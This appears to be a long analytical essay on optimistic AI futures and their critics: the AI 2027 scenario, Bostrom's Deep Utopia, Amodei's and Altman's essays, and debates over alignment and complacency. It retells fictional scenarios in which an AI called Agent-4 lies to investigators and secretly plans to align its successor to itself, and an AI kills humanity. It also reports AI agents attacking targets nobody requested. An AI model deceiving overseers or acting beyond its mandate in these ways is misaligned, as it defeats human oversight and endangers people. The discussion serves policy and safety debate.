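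Relying on an assumption is not a fault in itself, because every plan assumes some success. A city planning a new railway assumes that the tunnels will hold, which doesn't make the planners complacent. Even Plan A, in which people spend years on alignment, assumes that politicians cooperate. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that the scenario is "deliberately a bit optimistic" about the government's choices and assumes that it does what the authors recommend. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement admired the scenario but wanted a list of its political assumptions. One of them is that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from their dealings with China.

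Critics can answer that engineers have built thousands of tunnels and know roughly how often they fail. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so a reader asked to assume that somebody will has no track record for judging how big that assumption is.

The evidence that readers forget what an author assumed is indirect. None of the experiments on hopeful messages described earlier asked readers afterwards what the author had taken for granted. In experiments published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll had people imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American election. They then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely, though they knew they had only imagined it. Carroll did not test whether people remember a stated condition, but his result suggests that supposing an outcome can make it seem more likely even to someone who remembers supposing it.

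Another objection is that people can't judge how hard a goal is to reach until they have described it, so an author who describes the goal first isn't necessarily hiding anything. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. His team also thinks that imagining success can expose the difficulties. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), they argue that many proposals for handling AGI fall apart when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal improves the world. This defence covers authors who describe how to reach the goal, but not authors whose visions begin after the danger has passed, who never have to make the difficult part plausible.

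Readers who forget that a vision assumes alignment is solved will not necessarily underrate the danger. Many of them have other sources of worry, as the polls show. A reader who had never heard of alignment may learn from the phrase "if we solve alignment" that there is a problem to solve. If a vision raised her estimate of the risk from 2% to 20%, it would have made her more worried, even if the author's own estimate was 60%.

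### Supposition as a method

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for a 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence, openly assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and put its wealth to good use. He then asks what would be left for anyone to do. Losing paid work is the smaller problem, since people could fill their days with leisure, but the same technology would make much leisure pointless too. Someone who jogs to stay healthy would lose that reason if a pill made her just as fit, and a parent might wonder why she should teach her child to read when a machine would do it better. Bostrom then considers what could still make such a life worth living, including pleasure and the kind of artificial purpose that players accept when they start a game.

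The critics' argument has little force against this book. Bostrom sets aside the practical questions that usually obscure a question about value, much as a physics teacher ignores air resistance to explain how things fall. The odds of solving alignment don't affect whether his conclusions about jogging are right. He assumes good government as well as safe AI, so an attentive reader learns that a good future has at least two conditions. Careless readers might still decide that boredom is the main thing to fear from AI, and only a survey could show how many do.

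The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest made this assumption a rule by requiring every entry to describe a world with AGI and no catastrophe. No entrant could conclude that such a world was impossible, so the entries are not evidence that a safe path exists. The exercise was still useful because entrants also had to supply a timeline, and so had to decide where in it to put whatever kept the world safe.

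The author who called his own story contrived on the institute's podcast was not misled by its good ending, but readers who missed the podcast might have been. If contest organisers asked every entrant to publish a one-line estimate of the real odds beside the story, readers would see how likely the author thought that outcome was.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) first wrote an ending to *AI 2027* in which the race to build superintelligence continues and humanity dies. They then added a second branch, from roughly the same starting point, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The branches divide in late 2027, when people have reason to suspect that Agent-4, the best AI of the fictional American company OpenBrain, is misaligned.

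In the hopeful branch, a committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it meant to use to align its successor to itself. The company shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and notice any plotting. The researchers train many faulty models, study how each one goes wrong, and in January 2028 produce Safer-2, which is aligned.

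Superintelligence follows in April. The formal argument that it is safe seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it. Some researchers beg for more time, but the company continues because its Chinese rival is close behind.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how people solve alignment, rather than omitting the problem or merely asserting that it is solved, and they keep some doubt in the story. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a more pessimistic reviewer, writing for himself and not for the institute, calls the racing ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. He has some reason to, since the story goes from a lying AI to an aligned one in about two months. He doesn't object to exercises in hope, and has written one himself, but he wants authors to label them.

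Kokotajlo and colleagues did use an appendix heading to label their scenario a forecast and not a recommendation, and they wrote in a footnote that they hoped the events would not happen. Some online commenters thought the design undid the disclaimer, because a good ending placed next to a bad one looks like advice to follow the good one. The team's actual recommendation, Plan A, came a year later. In it, the US and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development for a decade, whereas in the hopeful ending of AI 2027 the president tries to defeat China.

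Readers disagreed about whether the ending was hopeful. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, call it an irreversible concentration of power, and a small circle of executives and officials does control the AIs in it. But Kokotajlo and colleagues say most people in it would do very well compared with what they expected in 2025, and they refer readers curious about the long run to *Deep Utopia*.

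The scenario's reception also gives some evidence about whether readers keep an author's conditions in mind. According to the reviewer, nobody connected with the project expected events to move as fast as they do in the story. The authors had chosen the most plausible next step at each point, which produces an unusually smooth sequence with no wars or scandals to delay it. In the story, humans lose control around the end of 2027, but the reviewer put the middle of the range of possible dates at 2030 or 2031. He predicted that people would say in hindsight that the forecast was too fast, and he regretted that the authors had put their warning about the pace where readers could easily miss it, such as in a footnote.

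A newspaper later partly proved him right. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, drops a qualification by treating the scenario as a timetable that Kokotajlo had postponed. But it keeps the word "possible", and the article explains that the AIs kill everyone in one of the possible endings. This was also a frightening story, and readers may be quicker to forget a condition that spoils a pleasant one.

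Kokotajlo and colleagues describe prosperity in nearly the same words in both endings of *AI 2027*. Growth soars, new medicines arrive every week, and AIs in government manage the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. In the ending where humanity dies, there are cures for most diseases in 2029, poverty has ended, and most people think that somebody has solved alignment. The AI kills them in the middle of 2030. Someone who saw only a page about the medicines could not tell which ending it came from. The story is invented, so it proves nothing about what would happen, but it shows that an account of cures and wealth, however detailed, gives readers no reason to believe that alignment has worked. For that, they would need an account of how people solved it and checked the result.

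### What could still go wrong

Barak, whose *You will be OK* offered reassurance to young readers, answered the critics' charge in a 2025 essay, *Machines of Faithful Obedience*. He believes that AI can greatly benefit humanity and that people can solve what he calls technical alignment, but says at the start that he won't defend either belief there. He defines solving it as training AIs to follow the words and intent of their instructions and to report truthfully on their reasoning and actions when people examine them. He doesn't expect a perfect guarantee. He compares alignment to encryption, where a slightly longer key makes a code far harder to break, though careless programming can still let an attacker in. He adds that nobody knows yet how quickly extra computing power would make alignment more reliable.

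Barak expects readers to think he has "assumed away" the risks. He replies that people may not solve a solvable problem in time. Partial success worries him more than total failure, because companies would release AIs that seemed reliable enough and discover the exceptions too late. Other dangers would remain even if alignment were completely solved. Countries might race to build deadlier weapons, or many people might lose their jobs before the benefits reached them. Obedience can itself be dangerous, since a government whose staff were all perfectly obedient AIs would have nobody to leak its crimes or refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons.

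This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Barak regards AI as safe, but it is weaker on alignment, because he grants the optimistic premises for the sake of discussion and then asserts that "we will be able to solve it". His brief defence is that superhuman AI requires a way to train systems on tasks too hard for humans to check, and that if people never find one, AIs will remain less capable and less dangerous. But truthful obedience is only one such task. A company might learn to train an AI to design better chips, where it can measure the result, well before it learns to train one to be honest.

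In the talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) doubts that alignment is the crucial issue. He thinks the danger lies in the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, whether people or machines wield it. He starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be some cheap, easily made technology capable of ending civilization. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for one.

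An aligned system might refuse to help a cultist. But armies and many independent developers want systems without such restrictions, and removing them costs little. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. One company's success with alignment would not protect people from everybody else's AIs.

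Nielsen even suspects that alignment work has added to the danger. Researchers who wanted safer systems developed a method of training models on human judgements of their answers. This method made ChatGPT polite enough to sell to the public, and the product's success helped start the present AI race. He compares alignment to arm strength, which an Olympic swimmer probably needs but which will eventually slow her down if she trains nothing else.

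Nielsen also states the strongest replies to his own argument. People have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. Someone in 5000 BCE told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have predicted ruin, but people developed laws and better governments. Nielsen answers that institutions may not adapt quickly enough to such fast-moving technology. His argument also depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists, and he acknowledges that nobody knows of one.

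If Nielsen is right, the critics are wrong that alignment is the hardest part, but the case for their conclusion is stronger. Even if an author repeats on every page that the good future depends on alignment, and readers remember it, they will still underrate the danger if they think alignment is the only condition. Suppose there is a 50% chance of solving alignment and, if it is solved, a 50% chance that people govern the resulting power well. The good future then has a 25% chance, but a reader who knows only about alignment will put it at 50%.

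Barak wants companies to invest more in making AIs reliably obedient before using them for important work. Nielsen would rather people who want to help work outside the companies, on government and on defences against dangerous technology, because a company profits from an AI that behaves well but has much less reason to pay to protect people from other companies' AIs.

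## Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and its critics

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI systems and also studies how they could cause disaster. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how good life could become with advanced AI. Some people who shared his fears about AI thought the essay hid those fears. Amodei has since written at length about the dangers, and Anthropic has changed some of its safety commitments, so readers can compare the critics' suspicions with what he and the company did next.

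### Five areas of life

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its makers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026, and he describes the 5 to 10 years after that.

Amodei doesn't expect powerful AI to solve everything at once. More intelligence doesn't help when something else is in short supply. Cells grow at their own pace, some data don't exist, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore asks how much each field would gain from more intelligence, and thinks biology would gain a great deal. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in the field. A few researchers make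 these discoveries repeatedly, often years after they became possible. If AI made them ten times as frequent, he argues, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

| Area | What Amodei thinks AI could bring | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, 95% fewer cancer deaths, a lifespan of about 150 years | Most confident here, though he expects to be wrong on details |
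| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | About as confident, with doubts about conditions rooted in brain structure |
| Poverty | Half of the health gains reach even the poorest countries, and developing economies grow by 20% a year | Optimistic about health, but calls the growth figure a "dream scenario" |
| Peace and government | Democracies stay ahead of autocracies, and courts and public services become fairer | Sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy by itself |
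| Work and meaning | People find meaning in relationships and difficult projects, under a new economic system | Has no clear answer on how people would make a living |

Growth of 20% a year is optimistic even as a dream, and it would still not quite bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level in the 5 to 10 years Amodei gives. The region's output of about $2,000 per person would reach roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, while China's is now about $13,000.

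Amodei's confidence falls from the top of the table to the bottom. The essay's title and its list of cured diseases make it easy to misread as five equally firm promises.

### Amodei's reasons and his condition

Amodei gives four reasons for having talked mostly about AI's risks before "Machines of Loving Grace". He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits whatever he said, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He worried that AI companies praising their own technology sound like propagandists or seem to distract people from the harms. He disliked leaders who talk like prophets guiding humanity to salvation. He also thought that much writing about advanced AI sounded like science fiction for a small subculture, so most people did not take it seriously.

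Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he believes that fear is not enough to motivate people, and that they also need something to fight for, an outcome good enough for everyone that they would put their quarrels aside. This is a version of the argument that hope sustains long work, but he gives no evidence that hopeful readers do more.

Amodei says in his second paragraph that he is describing a world in which everything goes right. He repeats the condition near the end and adds that he doesn't know whether such a world is realistic. In a parenthesis, he assumes alignment is solved and says that an unaligned AI would mean "we're back to talking about risks".

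Amodei is less guarded in his closing pages. He argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness and cooperation lead in time to democracy and the rule of law, that humanity was already heading that way at least as a "statistical tendency", and that AI offers a chance to get there sooner. Readers who remember this ending might think history was heading toward the good future anyway, although his earlier condition presents that future as only one possibility.

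### What the critics objected to

One commenter on LessWrong reported that the word "extinction" did not appear on Anthropic's website or Amodei's own. Anthropic wrote instead about "catastrophic" risk, a term that for most readers includes far smaller events, such as $100 million in damage. The commenter suspected that a company selling AI was sharing its beliefs selectively. The public had a long, readable account of better health and less poverty, but nothing comparable on how AI could kill everyone.

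The same discussion included evidence on the other side. Amodei had told Congress in written testimony that existential risk was a serious possibility, and he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He had stated his fears publicly, but few people read congressional testimony, so the complaint about what Anthropic gave ordinary readers still stood.

Another commenter answered that the essay deliberately sets misalignment aside, assuming that somebody finds a way of aligning AI and that it costs so little that nearly every other developer adopts it too. The commenter added that public essays can't carry much nuance. This defends Amodei against the charge of deception, but a reader could easily take his condition, "if everything goes right", to mean an absence of bad luck, when it includes a scientific breakthrough and its adoption by competing companies. The answer also explained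 only one essay, while the complaint was about everything Anthropic had published.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, objected to Amodei's strategy. In the essay's section on peace, Amodei recommends an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly, securing its supply of chips and keeping them from its adversaries. The coalition would use the lead for military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hopes that even its worst adversaries would eventually accept the offer. In "The hopium wars" (2024), Tegmark argued that nobody can win such a race, because nobody knows how to control the system the winner would build.

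This objection applies despite Amodei's condition. Most of the essay describes a future and leaves the reader to decide what to do about it, but the entente is advice to governments about what to do now, before anyone knows whether alignment will work. Amodei recommends it because he fears that dictators will have the most powerful AI. That fear may seem more pressing than Tegmark's to people who think developers will probably learn to control advanced AI, but anyone who thinks they will probably fail has little reason to care which side builds it first.

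### "The Adolescence of Technology"

The commenter who suspected selective sharing had considered a more innocent explanation, that Amodei was writing things out of order and would soon publish an equally thorough account of the existential threats, but thought it unlikely. Fifteen months later, Amodei published such an account, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026) gives its length as about 20,000 words, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a sequel to the first essay, written to provoke a public debate.

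Amodei says he wants to "jolt people awake". He lists five dangers: AIs with hostile goals, people who use AI for mass destruction, rulers or companies that use it to seize power, economic upheaval, and the instability that very rapid change may bring. He writes that an AI might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because it concludes that it is in a video game and must defeat the other players. Like Rudolf and Florence, he thinks AIs that learn from stories about rebellious machines might come to behave like those machines.

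This is strong evidence against the suspicion that Amodei meant to give the public only the pleasant half of his beliefs, though he was slow to share the rest. He also confirms that the 2024 essay was the dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks.

People more worried than Amodei were only partly satisfied. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading the essay. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he objects to the label "autonomy risks" for what he would call an AI takeover or everyone dying, because it makes the warning easier to dismiss for readers who would rather not listen. He also thinks Amodei treats a country of geniuses as a stopping point, when such a country would quickly build something far more capable.

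Mowshowitz's sharpest objection is to how Amodei treats people who are more afraid of AI than he is. Amodei criticises "doomerism", by which he means both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He says pessimists assume an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that writers use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it makes the reasoning easier to follow, and that an AI with a hundred goals would find power just as useful. If Mowshowitz is right, readers who trust Amodei may dismiss the strongest argument for the danger without having encountered it.

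Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that it should act as if alignment might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence that it was not. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger. The two passages are not quite about the same thing, since Amodei was discussing how far governments should regulate. But if Anthropic still held to its 2023 rule, it would have a reason to want governments to follow that rule too.

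### The dropped pledge to pause

A month after the January essay, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more dangerous. The new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

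This fact supports the complacency charge more than any other in Amodei's record. Anthropic removed a rule that might have cost it money when its leader had just called for courage in the face of economic interests. But the exception is about rivals, and gives no sign that Anthropic thought the danger had shrunk. Someone who believes a competitor will build the dangerous system anyway can carry on while as frightened as ever, and Kawall's definition of complacency would not cover him. The public would face the same danger whatever the motive, so the loss of the pledge matters a great deal for safety. It is weaker evidence about the effects of hopeful writing, because competition could have produced the same decision even if Amodei had never written about curing cancer.

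### The call to slow down

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and progress had sped up since the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

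Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei still thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of those early models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. But he thought an extra year or two of research with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

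If Amodei wrote this sincerely, he is not complacent, but his critics question his sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the harms worse but thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be reconciled. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had already filed draft papers with American regulators for a possible sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that banks obey supervisors because the government can punish them.

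The terms of the proposal matter more here than the timing of the share sale. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A slowdown that binds everyone would hurt Anthropic's commercial position much less than one it undertakes alone, so asking for it is weaker evidence of alarm than a unilateral pause would be. The commitment on evaluators is real, but it also involves less sacrifice than a unilateral pause.

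Other company leaders mostly welcomed the essay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk agreed in a three-word reply. Governments did not welcome the essay. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Xi's response fits one of Mowshowitz's complaints, that Amodei's adversarial language about China makes a good outcome harder to reach. By September, Amodei had moved some way towards Tegmark's position. He now wanted an agreement with China, which he had earlier hoped to outrun, but he still supported keeping advanced chips from it.

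### "Very small" risks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI companies could let AI improve itself. He also wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". He called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

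The promise to stop resembles the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe about safety in general. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong. He is also frustrated that Amodei's essays keep opening with AI's great potential, and that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. He thinks the evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

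"Very small" is closer to what critics of positive visions fear than anything in the first essay, because Amodei is now making a claim about the size of the danger. Its effect on readers depends on whose choices they have in mind. In the earlier arithmetic, an effort that removed a quarter of a 20% risk lowered it by 5 percentage points. If the right choices can remove nine-tenths of the risk, they lower it by 18 points. That gives voters more reason to press Congress if they think it has yet to choose, but less if they think Anthropic is already making those choices.

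In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, infers that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be nearly enough. Lifland thinks instead that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate, and to resume slowly only if the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race. He also commends Amodei for setting out his views in public.

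### The author's conduct and the readers' response

Amodei's later record shows that writing a hopeful vision did not stop him from warning about the risks, but it does not show how the vision affected its readers. Someone who read about cured diseases in 2024 may never have opened his 2026 essays, and would have been just as reassured or inspired whatever he wrote later. The first essay could have moved readers to work on safety or calmed them whether or not he was sincere. Amodei attributes his change of mind to events in the summer of 2026, so it doesn't reveal the first essay's effect either.

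Explanations of the public mood have the same problem. Amodei thinks that by 2025 and 2026 the promise of AI was driving political decisions more than its dangers were, and he blames a backlash against sensational warnings. Mowshowitz blames lobbying by business and political interests, along with people's habit of treating each year without a disaster as proof that the warnings were exaggerated. Neither mentions the 2024 essay as a cause or has data that could separate these influences.

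Many people also read only summaries of essays this long. One summary of the January essay, which Mowshowitz links to, had 3 million views and presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. Whoever writes a summary can easily cut a condition such as "if everything goes right."

In one published response to the first essay, a reader drew the lesson that critics feared. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* quotes Amodei's statement that people need hope as well as fear, and concludes that a cynical focus on what can go wrong never produces progress. Amodei had written in his opening paragraph that he concentrates on the risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a good future. But this was one reader, who may have held the same opinion before reading the essay.

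## Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" and its critics

On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) on his blog, eight months after Amodei asked readers to imagine a world in which everything goes right. Altman told readers that superintelligence had already begun to arrive and that people would find it easy to live through. "The singularity" usually means the point at which AI surpasses human abilities and change becomes extremely fast. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with popularising the term in a 2005 book, which predicted that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045.

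### What Altman predicted

Altman had made much of the same case the previous September in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), where he argued that ever larger AI models had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence. He said it might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024). Three thousand days from then would end in December 2032. The dangers he mentioned were mostly economic. Jobs would change, and if computing power stayed scarce, countries might fight over it and the rich might keep it for themselves (heise online, *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*). Axios complained in *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) that he had not tried to answer the fears many people have about AI.

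Altman begins the 2025 essay by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own development. He says that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT, that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) now write computer code, and that some scientists report being two or three times as productive as before. AI researchers use these tools too, so today's models help to build better ones. He expects a similar loop in industry, with robots digging the minerals, driving the trucks and running the factories that make more robots. He thinks AI will probably produce new insights in 2026 and that robots might do useful physical work in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

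Much of the essay explains why Altman expects none of this to feel like an upheaval. In the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and "swim in lakes", even if physicists solve high-energy physics one year and space colonisation begins the next. His main reason is that people get used to things. They were amazed that AI could diagnose illnesses, and soon they were asking when it would find the cures. He compares progress to an exponential curve, which looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back. He concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he thinks the world will be getting rich fast enough to consider new policies, and that people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution.

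Near the end of the essay, Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what humanity collectively wants over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. He gives alignment one 71-word sentence in an essay of nearly 2,000 words, and more than half of that sentence is about social media feeds, his example of a misaligned system.

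Altman doesn't claim that anyone has solved alignment, but he doesn't discuss how hard it might be or what happens to the good future if people fail to solve it. He never mentions extinction. He also writes that the "least-likely part of the work is behind us", and he ends by hoping that humanity will pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully".

### What he had written before

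Ten years earlier, Altman had sounded more like his current critics. He was president of the startup investor Y Combinator and had not yet helped to found OpenAI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and said we might not be able to survive it. Such a machine could kill people without hating them, he wrote, just as people don't hate the bacteria they wash off their hands. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate its development and thanked his readers, especially Amodei, for commenting on the drafts. That June, according to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

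In February 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Altman set out the company's approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He noted that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but promised that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He also argued for releasing gradually stronger models, to give people and governments time to understand and regulate the technology.

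| | 2015 posts | 2023 statement | 2025 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Risks to treat as existential | "Serious challenges" |
| A good outcome | Possible, but "not the default case" | "Far from guaranteed" | Likely to feel "impressive but manageable" |
| Request to governments | Create an agency and regulate developers | Gain insight into the largest training runs | None, though society should discuss "broad bounds" for users |

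A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* trusted the early posts because Altman had no money or reputation riding on AGI when he wrote them. Altman may also have changed his mind for good reasons. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT by 2025 without a catastrophe, which is some evidence about systems of that ability, though little about superintelligence. But on gradual progress, only his mood seems to have changed. In 2015 he warned that progress might suddenly accelerate out of control, or be so gradual that "we may barely perceive it happening". He treated gradual change then as one way people could miss the danger, but by 2025 he saw it as a reason for calm.

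His tone also depended on where he was speaking. Six weeks after the essay, he said in a podcast interview that "no one knows what happens next", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*.

Altman's more worried writing did not satisfy people who wanted caution either. In the 2023 statement he wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The following month, the Future of Life Institute quoted this passage in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and replied, "That point is now." OpenAI did not announce the six-month pause that the letter demanded, although Altman said it wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the statement to an imaginary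 one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. It called OpenAI's words very good but saw no plan to stop behaving like a normal AI company now. If that criticism is right, a company can be complacent while its leader writes about existential risk.

### Mowshowitz's reply

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing his thoughts, then quotes most of the essay and argues with it passage by passage. He thinks Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

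Altman finds it reassuring that the world is less strange than one might expect so close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz answers that the strangeness comes from building superintelligence, not from being close to it. He is also unimpressed by Altman's prediction that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. People did both in 1000 BCE, he argues, so the prediction amounts to saying that people will be alive in the 2030s, which is what's in dispute.

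Mowshowitz's best argument is against Altman's claim that people will adapt to AI as they have adapted to earlier technologies. He says that nobody adapts to decapitation, and that people can't adapt their way into competing with something far more capable than they are. Earlier inventions were tools that helped people do more, whereas a system that is better at everything would also do the new jobs. He gives the example of chess, where a person and a computer playing together could for a while beat a computer alone, until computers improved so much that the person added nothing.

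He also objects that "solve the alignment problem" is a goal, not a plan, and that Altman gives no hint that it might be hard. He thinks the two steps may even conflict. If everybody has a superintelligence and wide freedom to use it, it isn't clear how all those systems would also serve what humanity collectively wants, or who would decide what that is. Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the social media example gives the wrong impression, because feeds reliably serve short-term goals, while he most fears that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal at all.

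Mowshowitz's reply relies on the wider case about misaligned systems instead of arguing that disaster is the default, so readers who reject that case will find him less persuasive on the danger than on the gaps in Altman's reasoning. He is also guessing at motives when he reads the essay as saying "don't regulate me", since Altman never mentions regulation. Elsewhere he is more generous and offers an excuse for Altman's vagueness about new policies, which is that anyone who proposes a painful compromise before it becomes unavoidable invites attack and gains little.

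### A calm message for anxious people

James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter *Faster, Please!* advocates faster economic growth, liked the essay more but also thought Altman wanted to persuade people. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he suggests that Altman was responding to public anxiety about AI. Amodei had recently warned of 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis leans towards the "gentle" idea because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. He doubts Altman's timetable because he sees no sign of it in economic data, business adoption of AI, or financial markets.

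Pethokoukis doubts Altman's short timetable and thinks change may be gentle because it will be slow. Mowshowitz takes the timetable seriously and concludes that the change can't be gentle. Altman predicts change that is both fast and gentle, so he has to explain why people would have time to adjust to a transformation that he expects to take about ten years. His answer is that people adapt quickly, which is the claim Mowshowitz attacks most effectively.

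A calm account can still be useful. In 2023 Altman argued that gradual change lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI and decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". A worker who expects her job to change over several years can retrain, while a frightened one may try to ignore AI. But a calm account helps people adapt only if they learn from it what to prepare for. Altman says that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but not which ones or what a government should do about it. The writer Matt Yglesias, whom Mowshowitz cites, wished Altman would name the policies he had in mind.

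Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) mocked the essay in April, by which time nearly 600,000 people had read it. The article took Altman's central claim to be that AI has no real downsides because people get used to everything. That is unfair to Altman, who mentions lost jobs, misalignment and the concentration of power, but it suggests that critics are right that readers can miss or discount a vision's conditions. However, the essay did not make the writer complacent. He thought Altman's pronouncements sounded like sales pitches, much as the participants in Engagious' focus groups disbelieved a script full of AI's benefits.

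### A wrong forecast and a harmful one

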